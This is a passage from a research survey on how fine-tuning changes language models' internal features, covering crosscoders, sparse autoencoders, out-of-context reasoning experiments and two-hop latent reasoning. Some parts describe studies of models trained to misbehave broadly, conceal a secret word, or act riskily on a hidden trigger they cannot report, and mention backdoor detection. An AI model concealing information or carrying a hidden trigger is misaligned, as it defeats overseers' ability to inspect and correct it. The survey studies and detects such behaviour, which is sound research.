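But crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that are specific to one model, because training favors features that help reconstruct both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) demonstrated the problem with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. All the crosscoders tested learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

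Jiralerspong and Bricken's version reserves part of the dictionary for each model, and those features' directions in the other model are held at zero. It found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms too, some of which were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model. Every feature in the reserved part is exclusive by construction, so its being there isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. When they moved on to real models, they compared models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen, so those results don't show what fine-tuning adds to a base model.

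### Finding the effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is particularly hard to study with a crosscoder, because it may change activations only slightly and on few tokens. To address this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary's features for differences between the models. They added a term to the training objective that requires these features to predict the gap between the two models' activations without using the shared features. They also included text written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are likely to be more visible.

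Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known peculiarities. Six had learned to behave badly in general from training on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word while giving hints about it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers examined the three features whose directions were weighted most heavily towards the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the relevant behaviour and the examples that most activated the feature fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and two versions of the BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five.

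The researchers also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check whether it would find differences where none existed. The length ratios of the features set aside for differences stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the value for shared features. This suggests that the method doesn't report false differences when nothing has changed, but it is weaker evidence that the method labels features correctly when fine-tuning has changed some of them and only strengthened others.

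Kassem and colleagues got their most informative result about new concepts by strengthening the features in the models as they were before the narrow training. The original model correctly rejected one of the false facts, that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the cake-baking feature was strengthened. Strengthening the feature for general misbehaviour likewise made models give harmful advice that they didn't normally give. Kassem and colleagues conclude that this second feature corresponds to a capability that was present but normally inactive. If so, a feature can be specific to the fine-tuned model in the crosscoder's dictionary even though the original model could already respond to it.

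The preference for cats fit this pattern less well. When the researchers strengthened the corresponding feature in the original model, the model expressed affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The narrower preference may therefore depend on something else that training changed. Most of the original models had already been through instruction tuning, so a feature that was available before the narrow training did not necessarily come from pretraining.

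A simpler kind of dictionary learns only from the difference between the two activations, x_chat − x_base. Anything that fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out, which should make small changes easier to find. But the difference alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning strengthened an old feature or created a new one, because in either case it points along that feature's direction. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model.

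### Changes during supervised fine-tuning

Several studies from 2026 use SAEs to track supervised fine-tuning on a particular task. The SAEs were trained on the model before fine-tuning, so any new direction can appear only as a pattern of old features or as reconstruction error. The studies can still show which old features change and whether they matter for the task.

The evidence for reuse is clearest in mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths examples with worked solutions. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the most-changed features quickly reduced the model's accuracy on maths problems, while switching off random features left much of its ability intact. The researchers then gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt, without training it. Of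 the 100 features that changed most with the prompt, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Since a prompt can't change the weights, the original model must already have been able to activate those features for mathematics, and fine-tuning seems to have made it do so routinely.

Zhang and colleagues also used the features that responded to the worked solutions to predict which other subjects fine-tuning would affect most. In each of three models, the predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in exam scores across subjects. It would be hard to explain why the old features predict the effects of fine-tuning so well if those effects came mainly from new ones.

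Other measurements suggest more disruption. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96, but the cosine similarity between the SAE's feature strengths fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. Chopra takes this as a sign that the model changed substantially even though its activations appeared stable.

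However, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28, or 28% of their length. An SAE can greatly amplify this difference, because each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, and a small change can push many features across their thresholds. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the way an SAE encodes activations. Applying random changes of the same size to the activations would provide a baseline.

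Chopra also reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, disrupted more features in an early layer (30) than in a late one (10). This difference is less striking than it looks because the analysis takes ten features from each direction of change it flags as unusual. The counts therefore represent three unusual directions in the early layer and one in the late layer of a single small model.

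Training a language model on images is a good way to look for new features, because the original model has never processed an image. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which connects an image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They started with an SAE dictionary for the language model and trained it further on the combined model to track how far each feature's direction turned. They counted a feature as adapted if it was active on questions about images and its direction was among the quarter that turned most. About 5% of more than a million features qualified, though this share depends heavily on the cut-offs.

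Some of the adapted features specifically helped the model judge where objects are. Removing the feature for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points, and removing each of five others lowered accuracy on its own relation by 8 to 13 points. Accuracy on general questions about images fell by less than one point in every case. The researchers chose the spatial questions from examples that strongly activated each feature, so the drops in spatial accuracy were probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen questions.

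Llama presumably had a concept of "above" from text, and training on images may have both extended and altered it. The results therefore fit neither simple reuse nor wholly new features. But Naghashyar and colleagues also retrained the dictionary, and its directions can turn because it is adjusting to different text and images. A turned direction is therefore only indirect evidence that the model's concept has changed.

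### Is a sum of old directions a new feature?

Suppose that a base model has two features with directions d₁ and d₂, each of length one and at right angles to each other, and that it rarely activates them together. After fine-tuning, it often activates both with strength a. A dictionary from the base model describes the new activity as

a d₁ + a d₂

which is two old features in a new combination. A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model might instead contain the direction n = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and describe exactly the same activity as

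√2 a n

which is one feature that the old dictionary didn't have. If the dictionary's training penalises the total strength of its features, the second description is cheaper, because it costs about 1.41a where the first costs 2a. If training limits the number of active features, the second description uses one place where the first uses two. Either way, a combination that occurs often enough is likely to get its own entry. One researcher could then report reuse and another a new concept after looking at the same model.

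The new entry may not resemble its parts. In this example, n has a cosine of 0.71 with each old direction. For an equally weighted sum of k old directions at right angles to each other, the cosine with each is 1/√k, or 0.125 when k is 64. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found low cosines when they compared directions that controlled sycophantic, malicious and hallucinating behaviour in Llama with all 131,072 features in a crosscoder. The closest matches had cosines of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. They inferred that the crosscoder had not already learned these directions as features. That seems right, but each direction could still be a sum of many features that it had learned.

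Such a sum would prove little by itself, for the same reason that rebuilding a refusal direction from base-model features proves little. It is informative only if it is short or if there is independent evidence that the model uses its parts. This is why the limit of 64 features matters in the refusal experiment, and why we can't dismiss the unexplained three quarters by saying that a longer sum would cover it.

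Even the features in the old dictionary depend partly on chance and on design choices such as the dictionary's size. In one comparison of two SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features matched. When Chopra used a dictionary of about 16,000 features to study training on software tools, 42.5% of the disrupted features in the late layer seemed unrelated to any ability of an assistant. With about 262,000 features, and the same model and training, the figure was 12%.

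Whether fine-tuning has made a composite concept depends on how the rest of the model uses the combination. If later layers respond to d₁ and d₂ together in a way that their separate effects don't explain, and did not do so before fine-tuning, there is a good case for calling the pair a new unit, whichever dictionary describes it. Researchers could test this by activating the two directions separately and together in the model before and after fine-tuning. They could test Haiku's "harmful request" features the same way, treating specific harms and signs of a request as the parts.

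Researchers can also test for reuse without a dictionary. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, measured how a model's internal state differed between two programming tasks, using prompts for several programming languages. Adding that difference to the model's state for a language left out of the measurement could make it write a program for the second task in that language. The model evidently represented what a program does partly separately from the language it is written in. The researchers then fine-tuned models on an invented algorithm written only in Python, and the models could write it in several other languages. This suggests that training connected the new algorithm to the models' existing knowledge of programming, although testing the models' output can't show how.

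## Inferring a concept from scattered training examples

Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's fine-tuning data, so researchers testing whether a model can piece together a concept write their own data and leave the concept out. If the model can name or use the concept afterwards, it must have inferred it.

Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning without any of that reasoning appearing in the prompt or the reply. A model can do this while processing a prompt, as when Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Some of the reasoning may also happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict many separate examples.

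### Chatbots known only from descriptions

The early experiments tested something slightly easier, because the training data stated the rule for each behaviour and the model only had to follow it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with a simple task. One called Pangolin answers in German, and another responds to the name of a country with its calling code. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies, and then asked it to answer questions as each chatbot.

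When the fine-tuning data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots doing their tasks didn't help unless the data also contained paraphrases. A plausible reason is that a model can predict identical copies by memorising a string of words, whereas paraphrases share little except their meaning.

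Even small models could recall a chatbot's description after this training, but they were much worse at acting on it. The tasks were not new to GPT-3, which could already write German, for example. Berglund and colleagues note that unfamiliar tasks would have been a tougher test. Evans points out that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining facts without writing out the steps, so the 17% figure is dated.

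### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, also left out the statements. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos codenames such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these cities and other cities it knew. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a nearby city could make the answer obvious. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded it to the nearest 100 km. Each codename had 5,045 training examples, none of which mentioned the city's country, food or real name.

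Two of the training examples put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. Random error and rounding can make each figure up to 250 km off. The true distances along the Earth's surface for four candidate cities are as follows.

| Candidate | To Sydney | To Santiago | To Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16,960 km | 11,650 km | 3,210 km |
| London | 16,990 km | 11,670 km | 3,510 km |
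| Madrid | 17,680 km | 10,700 km | 3,350 km |
| Bamako | 16,850 km | 8,380 km | 4,470 km |

The Sydney figure allows any distance from 16,650 to 17,150 km, which excludes Madrid but leaves Paris, London and Bamako, the capital of Mali. The Santiago figure excludes Bamako by more than 3,000 km. Neither figure separates Paris from London, because the two cities are almost equally far from Sydney, and also from Santiago. Cairo is 300 km closer to Paris than to London, so a third example that put City 50337 at 3,200 km from Cairo would exclude London.

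A different random error could have changed the distance in this example to 3,400 km, which fits both Paris and London. Having many examples solves this problem. An error spread evenly between −200 and 200 km has a standard deviation of about 115 km, and the average of n such errors has a standard deviation of about 115/√n km. For 25 cities in roughly the same direction as Cairo, that is 23 km, far less than the 300 km that separates the two candidates.

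More generally, the support for a candidate city c after distances d₁, d₂, …, dₙ is proportional to

P(c) × P(d₁ | c) × P(d₂ | c) × … × P(dₙ | c)

where P(c) is how strongly the model favours c before it has any distances. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. It adjusts the weights to predict the distances better, and treating the codename as another name for Paris is an efficient way to do that, because the model can then use the geography it learned in pretraining.

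The prior P(c) can outweigh the evidence from the distances. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, roughly as far as London and Paris, which GPT-3.5 could distinguish. The distances were therefore precise enough in principle, but the model favoured the more famous city. It also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues chose five very well-known cities, so their success rates apply to concepts that are already prominent in the model.

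### How well GPT-3.5 identified the cities

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different codenames. Asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. To check that the models weren't simply inclined to say "Paris", the researchers also measured how often they gave each correct name regardless of the codename in the question. This baseline can't average more than 20%, because there are five correct names and each reply contains only one.

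The models could also use what they had inferred. When they picked a common food in the hidden city from five options, with the wrong answers taken from nearby countries, they put 57% of the probability on the correct answer. No training example had mentioned food, so the codename must have become linked to the rest of what the models knew about the city. But the models were worse at predicting distances to cities less than 2,000 km away. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data.

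The fine-tuned models could have identified the city during training, or they could have memorised the distances and worked out the city only when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that they hadn't fine-tuned. That model did no better than the baseline, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the city during training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning used 25 times as many examples per city and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing. GPT-4o did better with examples in the prompt, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

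Every prompt, in both training and testing, made the task easier by stating that a GPS company had given ID codes to the world's cities and that the assistant had access to their real names. Since the models were told that each code stood for a city, they only had to work out which one.

### A function known only by its outputs

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of simple arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. Each example was Python code that imported a function, applied it to a number between −99 and 98, and showed the output. A single example often isn't enough to identify a function. If 19 gives 6, the function could be x − 13 or x divided by 3 and rounded down. A second example in which 30 gives 10 would rule out x − 13.

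The training data covered 19 functions and included each one's output for each input about 13 times. After training, the researchers asked the models to define each function in Python. They compared the answers with how often the models gave the same definition for the other functions' names. A model that knew all 19 definitions but not which name went with which would score 1 in 19, or about 5%.

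The models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. Among the simple functions, they gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, for which they often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They had apparently learned that the function added a small number but couldn't state which one. The models could also often work backwards from an output to an input that would produce it, though the training examples always went from input to output.

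Simple functions might be easy to recognise because they are common in pretraining data, so the researchers tested much larger constants. The models could define even x + 883. In that version, the models' training data also included x + 883 combined with other functions, but never its definition.

The random names could have helped the models by giving them something to associate with what they learned. In another experiment, each model learned from the outputs of two unnamed functions, and nothing in the prompt indicated that there were two. When the researchers later asked which of five functions had produced the outputs, GPT-3.5 often answered incorrectly but still beat the baseline. The questions resembled the training prompts, so the models may have associated the functions with the prompt format instead of a name.

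GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They did not fine-tune GPT-4 on the named functions because of the cost. A larger model isn't always better, though. In an experiment with hidden variables equal to 0 or 1, Llama 3 8B was better than Llama 3 70B at stating a variable's value directly, while the larger model was better at using the value in some other tasks.

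### The constant-vector explanation

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that this kind of fine-tuning often adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input. This vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has, so the model does better on the training task and on other tasks that depend on the concept.

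They studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using a common method called LoRA that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, the fine-tuned model calculates

Wx + BAx

where B and A are the new matrices. In these experiments, BAx could vary across 64 dimensions, so fine-tuning could have changed the activations in very different ways for different inputs. Instead, it mostly learned something close to

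BAx ≈ s(x)v

where v is a fixed direction and s(x) is a single number. Wang and colleagues found this by calculating BAx for 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors pointed in nearly the same or exactly opposite directions.

Their clearest example comes from models trained to choose either risky or safe options in made-up scenarios, without labels showing which was which. Afterwards, these models could describe themselves as risk-seeking or cautious. The researchers interpreted the vector that LoRA had learned for the safe version by looking at the words it made the model most likely to produce, which included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

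The researchers then tested whether such a vector was enough by itself. They averaged the corrections that LoRA had learned and added the resulting vector to the original model. With this vector, the model could often identify the function 3x + 2, though less reliably than with LoRA. They also trained vectors from scratch, changing nothing else in the model. These vectors worked at least as well as LoRA in the city, function and risk experiments.

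For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename. A constant vector there changes what the codename means to the model without changing the meaning of other words. This is less surprising than one vector making a model cautious in general.

The evidence that the vector points at an existing concept is also weaker for cities and functions. If "City 12345" stands for London, an obvious candidate for the vector is the difference between the model's activations on "London" and on the codename. Adding this difference in early layers worked. But in the function experiments, the researchers compared the two kinds of vector directly and found that the learned vectors had very little in common with such differences. The learned vectors also had very little in common with each other when training started from different random values. The words that the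 Tokyo vector promoted had no apparent connection with Tokyo. Later layers might turn several different vectors into the same concept, which researchers could test by checking whether the codename and the real name produce similar activations in those layers.

The constant-vector explanation doesn't cover every case. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all of Gemma's layers, as people often do, the model learned the city and function training tasks but couldn't identify the hidden city or function. It succeeded only when they restricted LoRA to one well-chosen layer. They suggest this restriction prevented overfitting. The result shows that a constant vector can produce this kind of inference, but not that one did so in GPT-3.5, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI hasn't published.

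The explanation also leaves open how a model could learn about its own conditional behaviour. In another experiment, Gemma learned to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. A constant vector was enough to produce this behaviour, perhaps because it changed how the model's attention responded to the trigger. But the model couldn't report that it had such a trigger, whether it was trained with the vector or with LoRA. Because LoRA, the standard method, failed too, this experiment can't show whether some inferences need more than a constant vector.

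### From behaviour back to a name

Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. For example, a model that has learned that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German might also infer from a German reply that it came from Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, after fine-tuning them on descriptions of three chatbots but no examples of their replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave the models conversations in which the assistant had behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked the models what their name was and how they behaved.

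After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it already gave that name 49% of the time without seeing any replies. It couldn't reliably identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's typical replies. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

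The Pangolin result may not involve much reasoning. If the descriptions tied "Pangolin" closely to "German", German text could lead the model to produce the name by association alone. Imran and colleagues also consider another explanation, in which the model first identifies the behaviour and then recalls which chatbot it belongs to. To distinguish the two, they suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, because association alone would tend to give the wrong answer.

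They also tested whether the descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn. They trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of the words began with vowels. A copy that had first learned the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while an ordinary copy needed seven. The copy that had learned the descriptions called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than before the first, so its advantage may not have come from recognising the behaviour as Axolotl's.

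Berglund and colleagues had found a similar effect with a better control. They used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, with a small reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German. Models that had learned Pangolin's description soon wrote in German 88% of the time. Models trained on the same data without Pangolin's description never found the larger reward. Imran and colleagues' ordinary copy of GPT-4o hadn't been trained on any descriptions, which could explain some of its disadvantage.

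### Old concepts under new names

The city experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning attaches new names to existing concepts. Before fine-tuning, "City 50337" had no particular meaning to the model, and afterwards the model linked it to the right country and food. The model already had the concept of Paris. The same is true of Pangolin and German. The model's preference for Istanbul over Ankara suggests that fine-tuning attaches new names most easily to concepts that are already prominent.

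Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, based on experiments with five models, that fine-tuning can link concepts even when they have no causal connection. They argue that this tendency explains both why models draw correct conclusions from new facts and why they make things up.

The function experiment comes closer to showing a composite concept. The base model probably had no ready-made concept of adding 883, but it surely had concepts of addition and of the number 883. The wrong answers for x + 5 had the right operation but the wrong constant, which also suggests that the two are separate parts. In Gemma, one vector at the codename was enough for the model to describe 3x + 2 in both words and code, as we would expect if the function had become a single unit.

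But nobody checked in these experiments whether such a vector is built from the model's existing representations of the operation and the numbers. One test would be to replace the part of the vector that represents 883 with a part that represents another number. If the model then described and calculated x plus the new number, the function would be a combination of existing concepts. If the vector had no such parts, fine-tuning might have stored the function in some other way.

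The models were also poor at combining the functions they had learned. Training included sums and compositions of eight of the 19 functions, and the researchers tested whether the models could combine the other eleven in the same ways, excluding the two with true-or-false outputs. Accuracy was 20% above the baseline for adding and subtracting two functions' outputs, but only 6% above it for applying one function to the output of another. A concept that works as a unit should be easier to combine than this, though the arithmetic may have been part of the difficulty.

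Newer models may do better. The most capable model Treutlein and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and the most recent one in these experiments, Gemma 3, dates from 2025. Evans's March 2026 reading list includes no inductive studies from after 2025, so it isn't clear whether current models can infer more complex concepts or only identify simple ones more reliably.

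## Combining a newly taught fact with one already known

GPT-3.5 could connect a newly learned codename with what it already knew about Paris, but it had trouble combining two newly learned functions. Two-hop questions allow a cleaner comparison, because the same kind of question can join a new fact to an old one or to another new one. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", for example, the model has to get from Russ to the spouse (the first hop) and from the spouse to a city (the second hop). Researchers call the spouse the bridge entity.

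Researchers test whether a model can chain facts internally by making it answer immediately. If it could first write "Russ is married to Hay", the second hop would become an ordinary question about a name in the text. Researchers also have to rule out shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" just because it has often seen her name near that country's. The Dallas prompt has the same weakness. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model can't have seen them before.

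### Two newly taught facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once directly. These demonstrations were meant to teach a general method that the model could apply to the other 243 triplets. For those, the training data included only the single facts, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased each question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

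The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models answered questions about single facts with high accuracy, and they could combine the facts when they reasoned in writing. When they had to combine the facts and answer directly, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss, −log p(correct answer), which would reveal even a slight preference for the right city. Throughout training, it stayed about the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions. Removing the demonstrations from Llama's training data made no difference to its direct answers.

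### Two attempted repairs

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the model can look up the spouse's birthplace only after it has found the spouse. If fine-tuning stored Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, the model would identify Hay too late to use the second fact. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained only layers 0–12 of Llama on the marriages, then only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on the two-hop examples, and repeated the sequence. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

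Layer order probably wasn't the only problem. If fine-tuning stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the original models should have answered about half the questions.

The other repair addressed the intermediate step. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so a model can memorise that the birthplace of Russ's spouse is Showing without ever representing Hay. The researchers added a term that rewarded it for representing Hay along the way:

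total loss = ordinary loss + c × (mismatch between h and the bridge entity)

Here h is the activation vector in layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase that describes the spouse, and c is the weight of the new term. In one version, the model's output layer had to produce the name "Hay" when applied to h. In the other, h had to point in the same direction as the model's input embedding for "Hay". The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, and its direct answers didn't improve.

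This failure is less informative than the first. The model never learned to identify the spouse on held-out questions, so the experiment can't show whether identifying the spouse would have been enough. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the added term also didn't train the model to use the spouse's name for a second lookup.

They suspect that the problem arises because the model has to use the bridge entity in two ways. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it what to do after reading that word. A representation that is good for producing a name may not work when later layers need to look something up with it. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model produces the name and then reads it. Putting the facts in the right layers would not avoid it, which may be why that repair failed.

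### Facts in the same document

Llama did better when the two facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. It still answered some questions correctly when the documents also included irrelevant details about the couple, such as their heights. Accuracy dropped when facts about other couples were inserted between the two facts, and fell to chance with ten other couples, although the loss remained slightly better than chance. Without fine-tuning, Llama could combine invented facts if the prompt contained them, even alongside facts about ten other triplets.

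When Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to associate them directly, as Balesni and colleagues note. The same-document result may therefore come from learning this third fact rather than chaining the other two. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to them together and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

### A new fact followed by an old one

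Balesni and colleagues then taught Llama only the fact for the first hop and relied on pretraining for the second. For example, a model that has learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often answer "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" even though no training example connects Kevin with the language's creator.

The researchers made 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 facts that linked invented people to real things, such as countries or programming languages. They trained separate models on each dataset and asked 63 types of two-hop question. The models recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. Since a model can't combine facts it doesn't know, the most it could have answered this way is roughly 65%,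 so Llama probably answered about three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts. Accuracy varied widely between subjects.

The researchers checked the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases, and none of these explained the difference between the two experiments. The explanation also can't simply be that fine-tuning stores facts in a form that a model can't reason with, because then the new fact about Kevin would have been useless too. Balesni and colleagues found the result surprising and left it unexplained.

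### Extractive structures

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) offer a partial explanation in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and then correctly answers that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng and colleagues divide the parts of the model responsible for this answer into three groups. *Informative* components store the new link between John Doe and Tokyo. *Upstream* components turn the words of the question into a signal that activates this link, and *downstream* components use Tokyo to produce the answer Japanese. The upstream and downstream components, which the paper calls extractive structures, come from pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to store the new link where they can use it.

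To find the informative components, the researchers gave the original model the fine-tuned weights of one component C at a time:

informative score of C = R(original model with C's new weights) − R(original model)

where R measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, for example by its log-probability. To find downstream components, they kept C's original weights but gave it the input it would receive in the fine-tuned model. A component counted as upstream if its output mattered more once the layers after it had their new weights. In practice, the researchers used a linear approximation of these scores to save computation.

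They tested the open model OLMo-7b with the new fact as either the first or the second hop. In the second case, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The scores pointed to early and middle layers when the new fact came first, and to late layers when it came second. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the model again with some layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer to the two-hop questions, where 0 is the top rank.

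| Layers frozen | New fact in first hop | New fact in second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in every condition except the last, in which it received no training. A model can therefore recall a fact but store it where a particular inference can't use it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* similarly found that models retrieve facts from fine-tuning by two routes, one at the tokens that name an entity and one at the last token before the answer, and that some facts needed both.

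A good rank is easier to achieve than a correct answer, so these results aren't directly comparable with Llama's 20%. Feng and colleagues also found that models often made such inferences only at certain learning rates. They concentrated on the rates that worked most reliably.

### Where the extractive structures come from

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops extractive structures when its pretraining data includes a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can either memorise the consequence or learn to derive it from the stored fact, and learning to derive it would also help with facts learned later. If this is right, the development of these structures depends on the order of the training data.

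In one experiment, researchers assigned an animal to each of a set of cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on "dax" facts and the "wug" facts these implied, then taught them "dax" facts about new people and tested them on the matching "wug" facts. All the models learned the training data, but those trained on all the "wug" facts before the "dax" facts did much worse on the new people than those trained in the opposite order or on both mixed together. The effect appeared in OLMo and three other models of similar size. OLMo still generalised slightly when the "wug" facts came first, so another mechanism may also contribute.

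In a second test, the researchers isolated the weight changes from learning the consequences and added them to a different model:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

W_F is the model trained on the original facts, W_F,Impl is the same model after further training on their consequences, and W_F′ is a copy that learned different cities for the same people. In the grafted model, the average rank of the animals that matched the *new* cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A control graft, from a model trained on the consequences alone, reached only 8.38. The difference in brackets therefore stored more than memorised answers, which would have given the animals of the original cities. Those animals also moved up, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had memorised some answers as well.

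The link between Tokyo and tigers and the invented relations weren't in the pretraining data, so later training had created a reusable way to draw a new kind of inference using the model's existing knowledge of cities. This goes further than the Kevin and Python example, where fine-tuning only had to supply one fact.

### Implicit chaining in small transformers

An earlier line of work trained small transformers from scratch only on invented facts, so that the researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) linked each of 2,000 entities to 20 others, giving 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer model on all the facts and on many two-hop chains built from 95% of them. The remaining 5% appeared only as single facts.

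The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but could then answer at most 9.2% of the held-out chains built from the 95% of facts. After around 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. The model never learned to chain the other 5%, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the jump by how much the model has to store. This experiment had 7.2 training chains for each fact in the 95%, or 273,600 in all. Memorising every fact and chain means storing about 314,000 items. A model that chains facts stores at most 80,000, because it needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Training slowly shifts the model towards the smaller solution, and does so faster when there are more chains for each fact.

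The same explanation covers the failure. Training never required the model to use the 5% of facts in a second hop, so it didn't lead the model to store copies of them in its upper layers. The model didn't have this problem when comparing two entities, for example by age, because it could look up both facts in the same layers at the same time. After long training, it could compare entities whose facts it had seen only on their own.

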